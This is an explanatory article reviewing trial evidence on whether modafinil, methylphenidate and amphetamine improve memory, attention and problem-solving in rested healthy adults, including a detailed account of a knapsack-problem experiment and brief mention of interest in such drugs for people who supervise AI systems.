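# Drugs that may improve human reasoning and memory: trial results, limits, side effects and use in supervising AI

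## What cognitive enhancers are and how trials measure them

A cognitive enhancer is a drug or supplement that a healthy person takes to improve attention, memory or reasoning. Researchers have studied three prescription stimulants most closely. Methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and amphetamine treat attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil treats narcolepsy, an illness that makes people fall asleep during the day. Caffeine, nicotine, some dementia drugs and many supplements also count as cognitive enhancers. "Smart drug", "study drug" and "nootropic" are looser names for the same things, though usage varies. In *Focus on Cognitive Enhancement*, Schifano, Bonaccorso and colleagues (2025) use "nootropic" for what clinicians give to patients with failing cognition and "smart drug" for what healthy people take.

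### History and present use

Chemists first made amphetamine at the end of the nineteenth century, and by the 1930s students were using it to stay awake. Schleim and Quednow (2018), in *How Realistic Are the Scientific Assumptions of the Neuroenhancement Debate?*, quote a 1937 editorial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* about students at the University of Minnesota. They had heard about the drug's effects after an experiment there and were buying it from drug stores to stay awake before examinations. A second editorial, a year later, gave a general warning about the drug. In September 1938 an experiment at the Military Academy of Berlin compared amphetamine with caffeine and placebo in students who were learning while short of sleep, a design similar to those of modern trials. The other two stimulants, methylphenidate and modafinil, date from the 1940s and the 1970s respectively.

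Corneliu Giurgea, a Romanian-born neurophysiologist at a Belgian pharmaceutical firm, coined the word "nootropic" in a French paper of 1972 (Mărgineanu, 2012, *Scientometria conceptului "medicament nootrop"*). He built the concept around piracetam, a compound from the firm's laboratories that seemed to help animals learn and remember without stimulating or sedating them. The claim that a drug could improve higher brain function without acting on any specific target was controversial, and trials in healthy people never adequately tested it. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) planned to include piracetam and its chemical relatives in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, which pooled the evidence on rested, healthy adults, but they found only one eligible study and excluded the whole group.

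Estimates of how many people take enhancers depend heavily on what a survey counts. At the high end, *Beyond attention*, a recent paper on methylphenidate and honesty, cites a global survey in which 14% of respondents had taken drugs such as methylphenidate in the past year to improve their performance, up from 5% in 2015. Schleim and Quednow argue for much lower figures. The largest and most representative surveys they reviewed often put non-medical use well below 10%, and many of those users had tried a drug only once or twice, sometimes for a party. In one study, 16.2% of respondents had ever used prescription stimulants non-medically, but only 2.5% did so two or three times a week. Among university students in the United Kingdom and Ireland, 3.4% were currently using modafinil to enhance their thinking and 0.8% were using methylphenidate.

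Some surveys also count patients together with people who take the drugs for enhancement. Of 598 Israeli students in *What Drives the Non-Medical Use of Stimulants Among College Students?*, 22% took stimulants, but 78% of those users had an ADHD diagnosis. By contrast, Schifano and colleagues report a survey of 1,453 Israeli medical residents in which 28% had used enhancers, and nearly three quarters of those users had no relevant diagnosis.

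### Enhancement and restoration

Enhancement means performing better than one does when healthy and well slept, which is what a rested student hopes for when taking methylphenidate before memorising a list of words. A doctor who takes modafinil after a night on call wants restoration, the recovery of performance lost to tiredness or illness.

Ethicists often define enhancement differently. *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement*, a paper on how neuroscience could inform the ethical debate, counts any improvement in a capacity as enhancement, however badly the capacity worked before, as long as the change improves the person's chances of a good life. The doctor's modafinil would then be an enhancer too. This definition may suit ethics, but it is a poor fit for interpreting trials, because a drug could help a tired person and do nothing for a rested one. Schleim and Quednow make the same point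 about patients with the example of insulin, which people with diabetes need and which can harm people without the disease.

The line between enhancing and restoring performance is not always clear. Sahakian, Bruhl and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of neuroscience on society*, discuss an older worker who wants to perform as well as in their twenties. A drug that achieved this would be enhancing compared with the worker's present rested self, but restoring compared with their younger self. So a claim that a drug "works" means little unless we know the baseline, which is how the person performs without it.

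### What the drugs act on

Nerve cells communicate across tiny gaps called synapses. One cell releases a chemical messenger, which binds to receptors on the next cell. Then either transporter proteins pull the messenger back into the cell that released it (re-uptake), or an enzyme breaks it down. A drug can act on any of these steps.

The stimulants act mainly on two chemical messengers, dopamine and noradrenaline. Dopamine is involved in motivation, working memory and the sense that something deserves attention, while noradrenaline is more involved in alertness. Methylphenidate blocks the re-uptake of both, so they stay in the synapse longer. Amphetamine makes cells release more of them. Modafinil also blocks the dopamine transporter, but weakly and in an unusual way, which is why Roberts and colleagues expect it to be abused less.

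None of this explains how the drugs would improve thinking, and Roberts and colleagues say the exact mechanism is unknown for all three. Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025) state their finding in their title, *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*. If they are right, someone on methylphenidate may do better on a dull test largely because they are more awake and the test feels more worth doing.

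Acetylcholine, a third chemical messenger, matters for memory and attention. The Alzheimer's drugs donepezil, galantamine and rivastigmine inhibit cholinesterase, the enzyme that breaks acetylcholine down. Nicotine directly stimulates one family of acetylcholine receptors. Adenosine builds up during waking hours and makes people sleepy. Caffeine blocks adenosine receptors, so people feel less tired but still need sleep.

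### Trial designs

People who swallow a capsule in the hope of thinking better may try harder, and they may also score higher simply because they have seen the test before. Trials therefore compare the drug with a placebo, a matching capsule with no active ingredient. In a double-blind trial neither the participants nor the staff who test them know who has had which. (With stimulants the blinding is never perfect, since people can often feel that they have taken something.)

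In a parallel trial, each participant gets either the drug or a placebo, and the researchers compare the two groups. In a crossover trial, each participant gets both, on different days and in random order. *Pharmaceutical enhancement of complex problem-solving in healthy adults* (2017), a trial registration, describes a typical crossover. Healthy volunteers took 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 30 mg of methylphenidate, 200 mg of modafinil and a placebo, one at a time and at least seven days apart, and started a set of tests 90 minutes after each capsule.

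The gap between sessions, called a wash-out period, is meant to keep the first treatment from affecting the second session. This effect, called carry-over, usually makes a drug look weaker than it is, according to *Including variants on randomized trials* (Higgins, Eldridge and Li, 2024), a chapter of the standard handbook for medical reviews. Most people also do better on a test the second time, so researchers give half the participants the drug first and the other half the placebo first, which cancels out the practice effect.

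Crossover trials are attractive because they are precise. People differ a great deal in memory and attention, and in a parallel trial those differences make a drug's effect harder to detect. A crossover trial reduces this problem by comparing each person's score on the drug with their own score on placebo. The gain in precision depends on how strongly those two scores correlate. Where a trial did not report that correlation, Roberts and colleagues assumed 0.70. At that value, if scores vary equally on drug and placebo, the variance of the drug–placebo difference is 30% of what it would be if the scores were uncorrelated, and a crossover trial of 30 people is as precise as a parallel trial with two groups of 100.

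Even so, with 30 people and those assumptions, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the result) is about 0.14 of the spread of scores, so a trial would often fail to distinguish a true effect of 0.2 from chance. Most trials in this field have about 30 participants. The ten amphetamine studies that Roberts and colleagues pooled had 337 participants in total. Researchers therefore rely on meta-analysis, which combines many trials into one weighted average.

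Publication bias arises when trials that find an effect are more likely to be published than trials that don't, and it inflates the average effect in a meta-analysis. One way to check for it is to see whether small trials report larger effects than big ones. Roberts and colleagues saw this pattern in their plots for modafinil and methylphenidate, but when they ran a formal test (Egger's test) on each, they found no significant evidence of bias. These results offer limited reassurance because methylphenidate's p-value was 0.11, just above their threshold for suspicion of 0.10. They also had to leave out 22 papers that lacked usable numbers, many of which reported no effect. They acknowledge that the true averages may be smaller than the ones they published.

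Trials can also miss a real effect. If rested students can already remember every item on a list, no drug can raise their scores, so the trial will find no benefit even if the drug works. Psychologists call this a ceiling effect. Sahakian and colleagues cite a trial that avoided it by using a difficult version of a spatial memory test, on which modafinil improved performance. To address the same problem, Roberts and colleagues used only the hardest level of each task when a trial reported several. They also used the highest dose and the testing time closest to the drug's peak in the blood. These choices are reasonable for finding out whether a drug can do anything at all, but they probably make the averages overstate the benefit in everyday use.

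### The standardised mean difference

One trial counts words recalled, another counts missed signals, a third times responses in milliseconds. To average them, researchers convert each result to a common scale, the standardised mean difference (SMD):

SMD = (drug mean − placebo mean) / pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average, and the "pooled" standard deviation combines the spread under drug with the spread under placebo. When lower scores are better, as with errors, the analyst flips the sign so that a positive SMD always means better performance on the drug.

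Higgins and colleagues give an example in which ten people score an average of 7.0 with the treatment and 6.5 without it. The standard deviations are 2.38 and 2.21, which pool to about 2.30. Dividing the 0.5-point difference by 2.30 gives an SMD of 0.22. Its standard error is 0.26, larger than the effect itself, so the trial alone is not enough to distinguish a small benefit from none.

By a convention that goes back to the psychologist Jacob Cohen, an SMD of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Hopkins and Rowlands explain the SMD in terms of overlap: when it is small, the drug and placebo scores cover almost the same range. If scores follow a bell curve, one can convert an SMD into a percentile, which is the share of placebo scores that an average person on the drug would beat.

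| SMD | Conventional size | An average person moves from the 50th percentile to about the | Chance that a random drug score beats a random placebo score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | small | 58th | 56% |
| 0.43 | small to medium | 67th | 62% |
| 0.50 | medium | 69th | 64% |
| 0.80 | large | 79th | 71% |

The table includes 0.43 because it is the pooled effect of methylphenidate on recall in Roberts and colleagues' analysis, the largest gain they could establish for any of the three stimulants. For comparison, chance alone would give 50% in the last column.

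An SMD depends on how much scores vary among the people in the trial. If a drug helps everyone remember 1.5 more words, the SMD is 0.5 in a group whose scores have a standard deviation of 3 words, but 0.3 in a more mixed group with a standard deviation of 5. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, warns about this in its handbook for cases where trials recruit different sorts of people. The average age in the stimulant trials was in the mid-twenties, and if the volunteers were also alike in ability, their SMDs would overstate the gain relative to the general population.

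An SMD from a drug trial can't be converted to IQ points by multiplying it by 15, the standard deviation of IQ scales. That would turn 0.43 into about six and a half points, but an IQ score combines many different tests, and a drug trial usually reports on one mental operation at a time. The operation might be recalling a list, staying alert to a rare signal (sustained attention), or one of the executive functions, which hold, update and switch between pieces of information and suppress unwanted responses. A gain on one operation does not bring gains on the others. Methylphenidate's effect on switching between tasks, for example, was 0.02. Suppose a drug adds 0.43 to one test in a battery of ten equally weighted tests that correlate at 0.5 with each other, and nothing to the rest. The total rises by less than one IQ point. The gain would also last only as long as the dose, whereas IQ tests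 are meant to measure something more stable.

Small gains might still matter to someone near a threshold. Sahakian and colleagues cite a report by Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences on the possibility that a 10% better memory score could raise a school grade or degree class. But this assumes that better laboratory scores carry over to exams, which laboratory trials do not test.

### Why people concerned with AI ask about these drugs

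People have to monitor AI systems, check their output and decide whether to trust it. Much of that work is long and monotonous, which makes it hard to stay attentive. A drug that kept supervisors alert or helped them reason through difficult cases would be worth having if it worked and its harms were small. Schifano and colleagues mention a similar proposal from military medicine, to use drugs to improve how operators work with machines. A more ambitious hope is that drugs could help researchers think better and so make faster progress on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend.

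## Modafinil, methylphenidate and amphetamine in rested adults

A single dose of a stimulant does little on average for someone who has slept well. Methylphenidate seems to help people remember lists and stay alert. Modafinil's average benefit is about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the results for amphetamine depend on which trials one counts. There is no good evidence that any of the three drugs improves planning or decision-making, though few trials have tested this.

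### One trial from start to finish

Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, tested 48 healthy men aged 21 to 36. Sixteen took methylphenidate (20 mg), sixteen modafinil (200 mg) and sixteen caffeine (200 mg). Each man took his drug on one day and a placebo on another, about a week apart.

The tests began 90 minutes after the men took the capsule. Each man lay in a brain scanner and saw 72 common German nouns for two seconds each. He recalled as many as he could about 20 minutes later, and again by telephone the next day. He also learned a second list through headphones, solved pattern puzzles that test logical reasoning, repeated digits backwards and thought up unusual uses for objects. The last test measured how fast he responded when a counter appeared on a screen.

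After 24 hours, the methylphenidate group remembered an average of 14.1 of the 72 words on placebo and 20.7 on the drug. The standard deviations were 8.4 and 10.1, which pool to 9.3, so the SMD is 6.5 / 9.3, or 0.70. The published test statistic implies that the men's two scores correlated at about 0.7, the same correlation that Roberts and colleagues assumed for other trials. That gives a standard error of about 0.19, so the data fit a true effect between roughly 0.3 and 1.1.

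Repantis and colleagues ran 45 comparisons like this one. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of them would look significant even if the drugs did nothing, so they corrected for this. Three results remained significant, none of them for modafinil. Methylphenidate improved next-day recall of the written list and made the men feel less tired, and caffeine shortened reaction times from 403 to 390 milliseconds.

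None of the drugs significantly changed logical reasoning. The share of attempted puzzles that the men got right went from 68% to 74% on methylphenidate, from 71% to 66% on modafinil and from 68% to 64% on caffeine. With only 16 men per drug, changes of this size could easily be due to chance.

The memory result also calls for some caution, because the methylphenidate group did unusually badly on placebo. The other two groups remembered 18.6 and 17.6 words on their placebo days. On their drugs, the modafinil and caffeine groups remembered 21.1 and 22.8 words, slightly more than the methylphenidate group did. Each man is compared with himself, so a group with weaker memories would not create a false effect, but an unlucky placebo day would. In support of a real effect, all four recall scores (two lists, each tested twice) rose on methylphenidate, by 0.54 to 0.70 standard deviations. However,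 they came from the same 16 men on the same two days, so they are not four independent confirmations.

The standard error is near 0.19, so a drug needs to shift scores by about 0.4 to reach significance, even before any correction. If modafinil's true effect is 0.1, a trial like this will almost always fail to detect it.

### What 47 studies add up to

Roberts and colleagues searched the literature in November 2019, a year before the three-drug trial came out. They found 47 usable studies of single doses in rested adults: 14 on modafinil, 24 on methylphenidate and 10 on amphetamine (one or two tested more than one drug). Each result counts in proportion to its weight:

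weight = 1 / (SE² + τ²)

Here SE is the result's standard error and τ² is the estimated variance of the true effect across trials. More precise trials therefore get more weight, but this advantage shrinks when the trials' results differ more.

They sorted the tests by mental operation. Inhibitory control means holding back a habitual response, as in the Stroop test, where people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Updating means refreshing what one holds in mind, as when repeating digits backwards. The table gives the pooled SMDs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Each interval is the range of true average effects that fit the data reasonably well, so if it includes zero, the drug may have no effect.

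| | Modafinil | Methylphenidate | D-amphetamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.21) | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.32) | 0.21 (−0.06 to 0.47) |
| Recall | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.19) | 0.43 (0.20 to 0.65) | −0.10 (−0.32 to 0.11) |
| Sustained attention | −0.13 (−0.52 to 0.26) | 0.42 (0.19 to 0.65) | 1.08 (−0.40 to 2.55) |
| Selective attention | −0.01 (−0.16 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.36 to 0.42) | 0.98 (−1.15 to 3.11) |
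| Inhibitory control | 0.27 (−0.04 to 0.57) | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.21 (−0.15 to 0.57) |
| Updating | 0.28 (0.02 to 0.54) | 0.06 (−0.24 to 0.37) | 0.03 (−0.19 to 0.24) |
| Spatial working memory | 0.21 (−0.03 to 0.44) | −0.14 (−0.50 to 0.21) | −0.01 (−0.50 to 0.48) |
| Switching between tasks | −0.02 (−0.16 to 0.12) | 0.02 (−0.14 to 0.18) | only one study |

(One interval in the table differs from the published one. For sustained attention on methylphenidate, the paper prints −0.36 to 0.42, which repeats the line for selective attention and can't be right for an average of 0.42. The interval above follows from the paper's own test statistic.)

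The evidence is strongest for methylphenidate. The paper contains 21 separate tests of a drug on a mental operation, so one of them should look significant by chance. Methylphenidate's results for recall and sustained attention (p-values of 0.0002 and 0.0004) remain significant even after a strict correction for the number of tests. The other two significant results, methylphenidate on inhibitory control and modafinil on updating, both have p-values of 0.03 and would not remain significant.

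Even the two strong results rest on little data. The recall figure comes from four trials with 75 participants in total, and two of those trials found no significant effect on their own. The sustained attention figure comes from five trials, and it drops from 0.42 to 0.30 without one of them. In that trial the researchers measured how much people's reaction times varied on a letter task that requires self-control, which is quite different from watching for rare signals over a long period.

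Modafinil's most quoted benefit, a gain on updating, is fragile. When Roberts and colleagues removed the five updating trials one at a time, the result lost significance in three cases and became borderline in a fourth. They also found no significant evidence that modafinil's effect differs between mental operations (p = 0.25). *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (Kredlow and colleagues, 2019) pooled 67 effects from 19 trials, some of them in psychiatric patients, and found an average effect of 0.10, with no differences between mental operations or between doses of 100 and 200 mg. The simplest reading is that modafinil improves rested people's performance very slightly on all mental operations, moving an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th or 55th. It does more for people who have lost sleep.

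Roberts and colleagues report in their abstract that amphetamine had no effects, and they conclude that researchers can probably rule it out as an enhancer. The trials have not shown that amphetamine works, but their results are too uncertain to rule it out. Its average effect is 0.21, the same as methylphenidate's, but the amphetamine trials disagree so much that this average is very uncertain. Roberts and colleagues estimate that 91% of the variation among the trials' results is more than chance would produce. They also tested whether the effect was negligible, meaning smaller than 0.2 in either direction, and could not conclude that it was. Leaving out a single trial changes the result for sustained attention to a significant gain of 0.38.

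### How the reviewers' choices shape the averages

Roberts and colleagues kept only the highest dose from each trial because high doses best represent what people take to enhance themselves, and because nobody knows how to combine doses when the best dose may differ between mental operations. Linssen, Sambeth and colleagues (2014), in *Cognitive effects of methylphenidate in healthy volunteers*, found that the relation between dose and effect does differ between mental operations. Keeping only the highest dose usually favours the drug, but it can also hide a benefit. In one modafinil trial from 2005, students on 100 mg repeated digits better and those on 200 mg responded more slowly, but the average included only the 200 mg results.

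Each task also contributed just one score, which two of the authors chose by discussion. This stops a trial with many scores from dominating, but the choice of score can determine whether a drug appears to help or harm. In one trial of amphetamine, 12 people did a test in which they had to respond to most signals and hold back on a few. On the drug, they responded faster but also failed to hold back more often. Roberts and colleagues counted these errors, under inhibitory control, and so recorded a loss, but they would have recorded a gain in attention if they had counted speed instead.

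Some of the sorting is also debatable. The analysis counts the Tower of London, a puzzle in which people plan a sequence of moves, as a test of inhibitory control. Roberts and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this, but other researchers use the puzzle to measure planning. As a result, the table doesn't show whether stimulants help with planning. The analysis also counts a test in which people match symbols to digits against the clock as spatial working memory, although it depends heavily on speed.

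The participants' average age was above 35 in only three trials, and six of the methylphenidate trials recruited only men. It is unclear whether the average effects hold for a 50-year-old.

A supplement to the analysis summarises the 22 papers that Roberts and colleagues had to leave out. By a rough count, 13 found no overall effect, five found at least one gain, and four did not report the comparison between drug and placebo. Including them would not shrink every average. For example, the methylphenidate average for spatial working memory is slightly negative and comes from only two trials, but one of the omitted papers, from 1997, reported that the drug improved spatial working memory and planning.

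### Why other reviews reach different conclusions

Ilieva, Hook and Farah (2015), in *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory*, analysed methylphenidate and amphetamine together, using 48 studies with 1,409 participants. They accepted only double-blind trials, averaged across doses instead of taking the highest, and asked other researchers for unpublished data. The average effect sizes were 0.20 for inhibitory control, 0.13 for working memory, 0.20 for memory tested within half an hour of learning, and 0.45 for memory tested between an hour and a week later.

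The last figure and the −0.10 that Roberts and colleagues found for amphetamine on recall do not directly contradict each other, because the two reviews measured different things in different trials. Of the eleven results behind the 0.45, the six largest came from one laboratory, which gave young men 10 mg of amphetamine and tested their memory for words up to a week later. Roberts and colleagues include none of that laboratory's trials and do not list them among the papers with missing numbers. Their recall average for amphetamine uses six results from three trials, and three of the six are scores for immediately repeating a string of digits.

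Ilieva and colleagues suggest that stimulants affect memory mainly through consolidation, the process by which the brain stabilises a memory after learning. If so, the benefit would show up the next day and not in a digit test that takes seconds. The methylphenidate trial described above loosely fits this idea. On placebo, the men's next-day score was 46% of their score at 20 minutes, and on the drug it was 53%.

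Still, this large effect comes mostly from one laboratory and needs replication elsewhere. In trials that used higher doses of either drug, the average gain in delayed memory was only 0.20 and not significantly different from zero. The low-dose trials averaged 0.64, but all of them came from the same research group, tested only men and tended to use longer delays, so it is unclear which of these features explains the difference.

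There were also signs of publication bias. Ilieva and colleagues used trim and fill, which estimates how many unfavourable results are missing and adds them back. This cut the estimated effect on delayed memory from 0.45 to 0.26, and on working memory from 0.13 to 0.06. They warn that the correction for delayed memory may be too large, since the lopsided pattern of results could reflect real differences between the laboratories. A true effect between 0.26 and 0.45 seems a reasonable guess, though amphetamine's effect is less certain than this narrow range suggests. In a 2013 trial by Ilieva and two colleagues, 20 mg of amphetamine had almost no effect on memory two hours later (0.01). *Neurocognitive, Autonomic, and Mood Effects of Adderall* (Weyandt, White and colleagues, 2018) notes that the participants still believed the drug had helped them.

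The two reviews have nearly the same estimates for inhibitory control, but only one concluded that there was an effect, because it had far more data. Ilieva and colleagues had 24 studies, 15 of them on amphetamine, including an unpublished one with 207 people. Their average effect was 0.20, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.30. Roberts and colleagues had only five amphetamine studies and got 0.21, with an interval too wide to exclude zero. Amphetamine probably makes rested people slightly better at holding back unwanted responses.

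The disagreement over modafinil has more to do with method. *Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects* (Battleday and Brem, 2015) reviewed all the studies of rested, healthy people published between 1990 and 2014, and its conclusions are much more positive. Most studies with basic tests found better executive functions, but only half found better attention, learning or memory. With more complex tests, modafinil seemed to improve attention, executive functions and learning consistently. A few studies reported that it impaired creative thinking.

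They based this on how many studies reported an improvement, without averaging the size of the effects. That method can mistake chance results for real effects when small trials run many tests. If a drug does nothing and researchers run ten independent tests without correcting for the number of tests, they have a 40% chance of at least one false positive. Two modafinil trials from 2003 show how much results can vary. Both gave young volunteers 200 mg and used several of the same tests. In one, with 20 people on the drug and 20 on placebo, modafinil improved digit span, visual memory, planning and the ability to stop a response, but slowed people down on three tasks. In the other, with ten people in each group, it had no measurable effect.

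Battleday and Brem's point about complexity is harder to dismiss, because easy tests can produce ceiling effects. In one trial of 12 men, modafinil helped only at the difficult levels of a planning task. But Roberts and colleagues found an average effect of only 0.12 even when they used the hardest level of each task. Even the hardest version of a short laboratory test may not be complex in the sense that Battleday and Brem mean. But a later experiment with much harder problems, in which people had to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a knapsack, did not support the idea that stimulants help more when the task is complex.

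A 2010 meta-analysis, also led by Repantis, found that methylphenidate improved memory in rested people and modafinil improved their attention. As the table shows, only the memory finding has held up with more trials.

No newer meta-analysis of these three drugs in rested, healthy adults seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Schifano and colleagues review the literature without pooling trial results. The results of newer single trials look much like those of older ones. In one trial, which Setionago (2025) describes for the news site PsyPost, a low dose of methylphenidate made healthy adults more accurate on some memory tasks but did not improve their cognition overall. Better recall of word lists does not necessarily carry over to coursework. Another trial gives its result in its title, *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*.

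Methylphenidate has only a slight effect on tests of executive functions even in adults with ADHD, for whom doctors prescribe it. *Benefits and harms of ADHD interventions*, an umbrella review (a review of existing meta-analyses), gives the short-term effect as 0.15. The modest results in healthy volunteers may therefore partly reflect the limits of what such tests can detect.

Tests of planning and decision-making are closer than word-list tests to what most people mean by thinking well. Marraccini, Weyandt and colleagues (2016), in *Neurocognitive enhancement or impairment?*, pooled trials that used them, partly to check whether stimulants make people's thinking rigid. The drugs improved accuracy on tests of processing speed, with an effect size of 0.28 in trials with 345 participants. They did not detectably change how quickly or how well people planned, how advantageous their decisions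 were, or how often they stuck with a rule after it had stopped working. Few studies had measured any of these, so a modest gain or loss could easily have gone unnoticed.

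## The knapsack experiment: more effort, worse solutions

Battleday and Brem suggested that stimulants help more with complex tasks, but few trials had used tasks complex enough to check this. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman, Coghill and colleagues gave healthy people problems that are hard in a precise mathematical sense. On methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine (a form of amphetamine), people spent longer on each problem and tried more combinations. Their answers were no better than on placebo, and probably slightly worse.

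### The knapsack problem

In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the task is to choose the items with the highest total value without exceeding the knapsack's weight limit. Items can't be divided. Budgeting and planning one's time are similar, since both involve fitting the most worthwhile things into limited money or hours.

Checking every combination is the obvious way to find the best answer, but each extra item doubles the number of combinations. Ten items have 1,024, twelve have 4,096, and sixty have about a billion billion. The problem is NP-hard, and no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the problem. A computer can still solve a twelve-item problem instantly. One standard method fills in a large table of partial answers, but Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*,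 point out that this takes far more working memory than people have.

People therefore use shortcuts. The simplest is the greedy algorithm, which adds items in order of value per unit of weight until nothing else fits. It can go wrong even with three items. Suppose the knapsack holds a weight of 10:

| Item | Weight | Value | Value per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |
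| C | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |

The greedy algorithm takes A first. That leaves room for a weight of 4, so neither B nor C fits, and the total value is 9. The best solution is B and C, which together weigh exactly 10 and are worth 14.

The Sahni-k score measures how hard a problem is for the greedy algorithm. It is the smallest number of items that must already be in the knapsack for the algorithm to complete the best answer. In the example, the algorithm fails when it starts with an empty knapsack, so the score isn't 0. If it starts with B in the knapsack, A no longer fits, so it adds C and reaches the best value, 14. The score is therefore 1.

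Finding that one item is easy here because there are only three to try. With twelve items and a score of 4, there are 495 possible sets of four to start from. The eight problems in the trial had scores from 0 to 4.

Murawski and Bossaerts had already given the same eight problems to 20 people without drugs. Participants tended to start with the items worth the most for their weight, as the greedy algorithm does, and then swapped items to look for a better combination. They found the best answer in 37% of attempts, while random trial and error would have found it in about 10%. So people search systematically, and a drug could disrupt that.

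### The trial and its main results

Bowman and colleagues recruited 40 people aged 18 to 35 (average 24.5) through campus advertisements. This was the double-blind crossover trial described earlier as a typical example. In each of four sessions, participants took one of the three drugs or a placebo and then worked on the eight problems.

Each problem had ten or twelve items. People clicked items to add or remove them, and the screen showed the total weight and value, so they needed little mental arithmetic. They had up to four minutes per attempt and tried each problem twice, without learning whether their answers were right.

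Participants found the best answer in 50.3% of attempts overall, and less often on problems with higher Sahni-k scores. The drugs did not significantly change the success rate (p = 0.11), but the estimated effect was a fall from about 50% to 46%. The data fit anything from a fall of nine percentage points to a rise of one, so a worthwhile improvement looks unlikely.

The value of people's answers did fall significantly (p = 0.02), but only by about 0.3% of the maximum. For comparison, Murawski and Bossaerts' participants averaged 97.4% of the maximum, and filling the knapsack at random would have averaged 85.3%.

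The effects on effort were much larger. People spent 29 seconds longer per problem on methylphenidate than on placebo, and 19 seconds longer on dextroamphetamine. A University of Cambridge press release gives the methylphenidate increase as about 50%, which implies roughly a minute per problem on placebo. People spent almost as long on the easiest problems on methylphenidate as on the hardest ones on placebo. They also moved items in or out of the knapsack about six more times per problem on methylphenidate and seven more times on dextroamphetamine. On modafinil the increases were nine seconds and two moves, and neither was significant.

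The trial's registration, *Pharmaceutical enhancement of complex problem-solving in healthy adults*, lists the accuracy of people's answers as the main outcome. The trial found no significant effect on accuracy. The value of the answers was a secondary outcome. Bowman and colleagues made no predictions about the results. For each outcome, they compared several statistical models and tested the drugs' effects in the one that fitted best. This is a sensible way to explore data, but it tends to produce p-values that overstate the evidence. The p-value of 0.02 for the small loss of value is therefore weak evidence that the drugs made answers worse. The evidence that people took longer and made more moves is far stronger, with p-values below 0.0001 for both methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine.

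### Amount and quality of effort

Bowman and colleagues measure the quantity of effort by time and number of moves, and its quality mainly by productivity, the average gain in the knapsack's value per move. Productivity fell on all three drugs, on average by as much as if the problems had become 1.5 points harder on the Sahni-k scale.

Productivity is a poor measure of how well someone is thinking. Taking an item out counts as a negative gain, so the gains and losses add up to the final value, and productivity is just the final value divided by the number of moves. Here are three ways to tackle the example above:

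| Moves | Final value | Gain per move |
|---|---|---|
| Put in A and stop | 9 | 9 |
| Put in B, then C | 14 | 7 |
| Put in A, take it out, put in B, then C | 14 | 3.5 |

Productivity is highest for the person who gives up after one move, the only one with a wrong answer, and lowest for the person who notices the mistake and corrects it.

The same thing can happen in the real task. Murawski and Bossaerts found that people soon stopped making progress on average but kept searching long afterwards. If a drug leads someone to make six more moves and the answer stays the same, their productivity falls, even if every earlier move was as good as on placebo. At least part of the reported drop must come from these extra moves. They explain less of the drop on modafinil, because people taking it made few extra moves.

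People's first solutions give better evidence of lower quality. Bowman and colleagues counted how many items in each person's first full knapsack belonged to the best answer, and found fewer when people were on the drugs (p = 0.003). The difference was about one item in every six attempts, if the published coefficient is in items. Longer searching can't explain this, because the extra searching mostly comes later.

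They conclude that the drugs made people's choices more random. This is plausible, since people normally build their first knapsack with something like the greedy algorithm, and random choices would usually match the best answer less closely. But people on the drugs may instead have filled the knapsack hastily because they felt ready to rearrange it afterwards. Either way, they started from a worse position, and the extra work at most made up for it.

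Other research supports the finding that stimulants increase effort. Kay and colleagues attribute the drugs' benefits in children with ADHD to greater drive rather than greater ability. In *Effects of methamphetamine on human effort task performance* (2025), a single dose of methamphetamine made healthy adults more willing to work for rewards. Among those who had been least willing, this was mainly because effort put them off less.

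Extra drive should help more with dull tasks than with tasks where the hard part is finding the right approach. Bowman and colleagues add that exploring at random can be a good strategy when outcomes depend on chance, which may be why stimulants have produced mild gains in some gambling-style tasks.

The participants also took four standard laboratory tests of reaction time, planning, spatial working memory and the ability to stop a response. Neither their scores nor the drugs' effects on those scores predicted how the drugs would affect their performance on the knapsack problems. A drug that improves someone's working memory score may therefore not help them solve a harder problem.

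### Did the best performers become the worst?

According to the paper, people with above-average productivity on placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while those below average tended to rise above it. People in the top quarter on placebo "regularly" ended up in the bottom quarter on methylphenidate, according to the Cambridge press release.

The claim rests on correlations between each person's results on placebo and on each drug: −0.43 for methylphenidate, −0.55 for modafinil and −0.21 for dextroamphetamine. If these compare people's productivity in two sessions, they are very surprising, because someone who is good at a task one week is usually good at it the next. Roberts and colleagues assumed a correlation of +0.70 between drug and placebo scores. A drug that only added noise would pull the correlation towards zero. To make it negative, a drug would have to lower the productivity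 of the most productive people so much more than that of the others that the ranking tended to reverse.

Regression to the mean is an obvious alternative explanation. Anyone who does unusually well in one session has probably been a little lucky, and will on average do less well in the next. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, explain that this happens whenever repeated measurements correlate imperfectly. Bowman and colleagues reject this explanation because the order of the sessions was random. Random order protects the comparison between average scores on a drug and on placebo, but not a comparison that starts by picking out the people who did best on placebo, since they would tend to do less well in any other session, earlier or later.

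Regression to the mean can't explain a true reversal either, because it brings the top performers closer to the average but does not normally take them below it. So the question is whether the correlations show a reversal at all.

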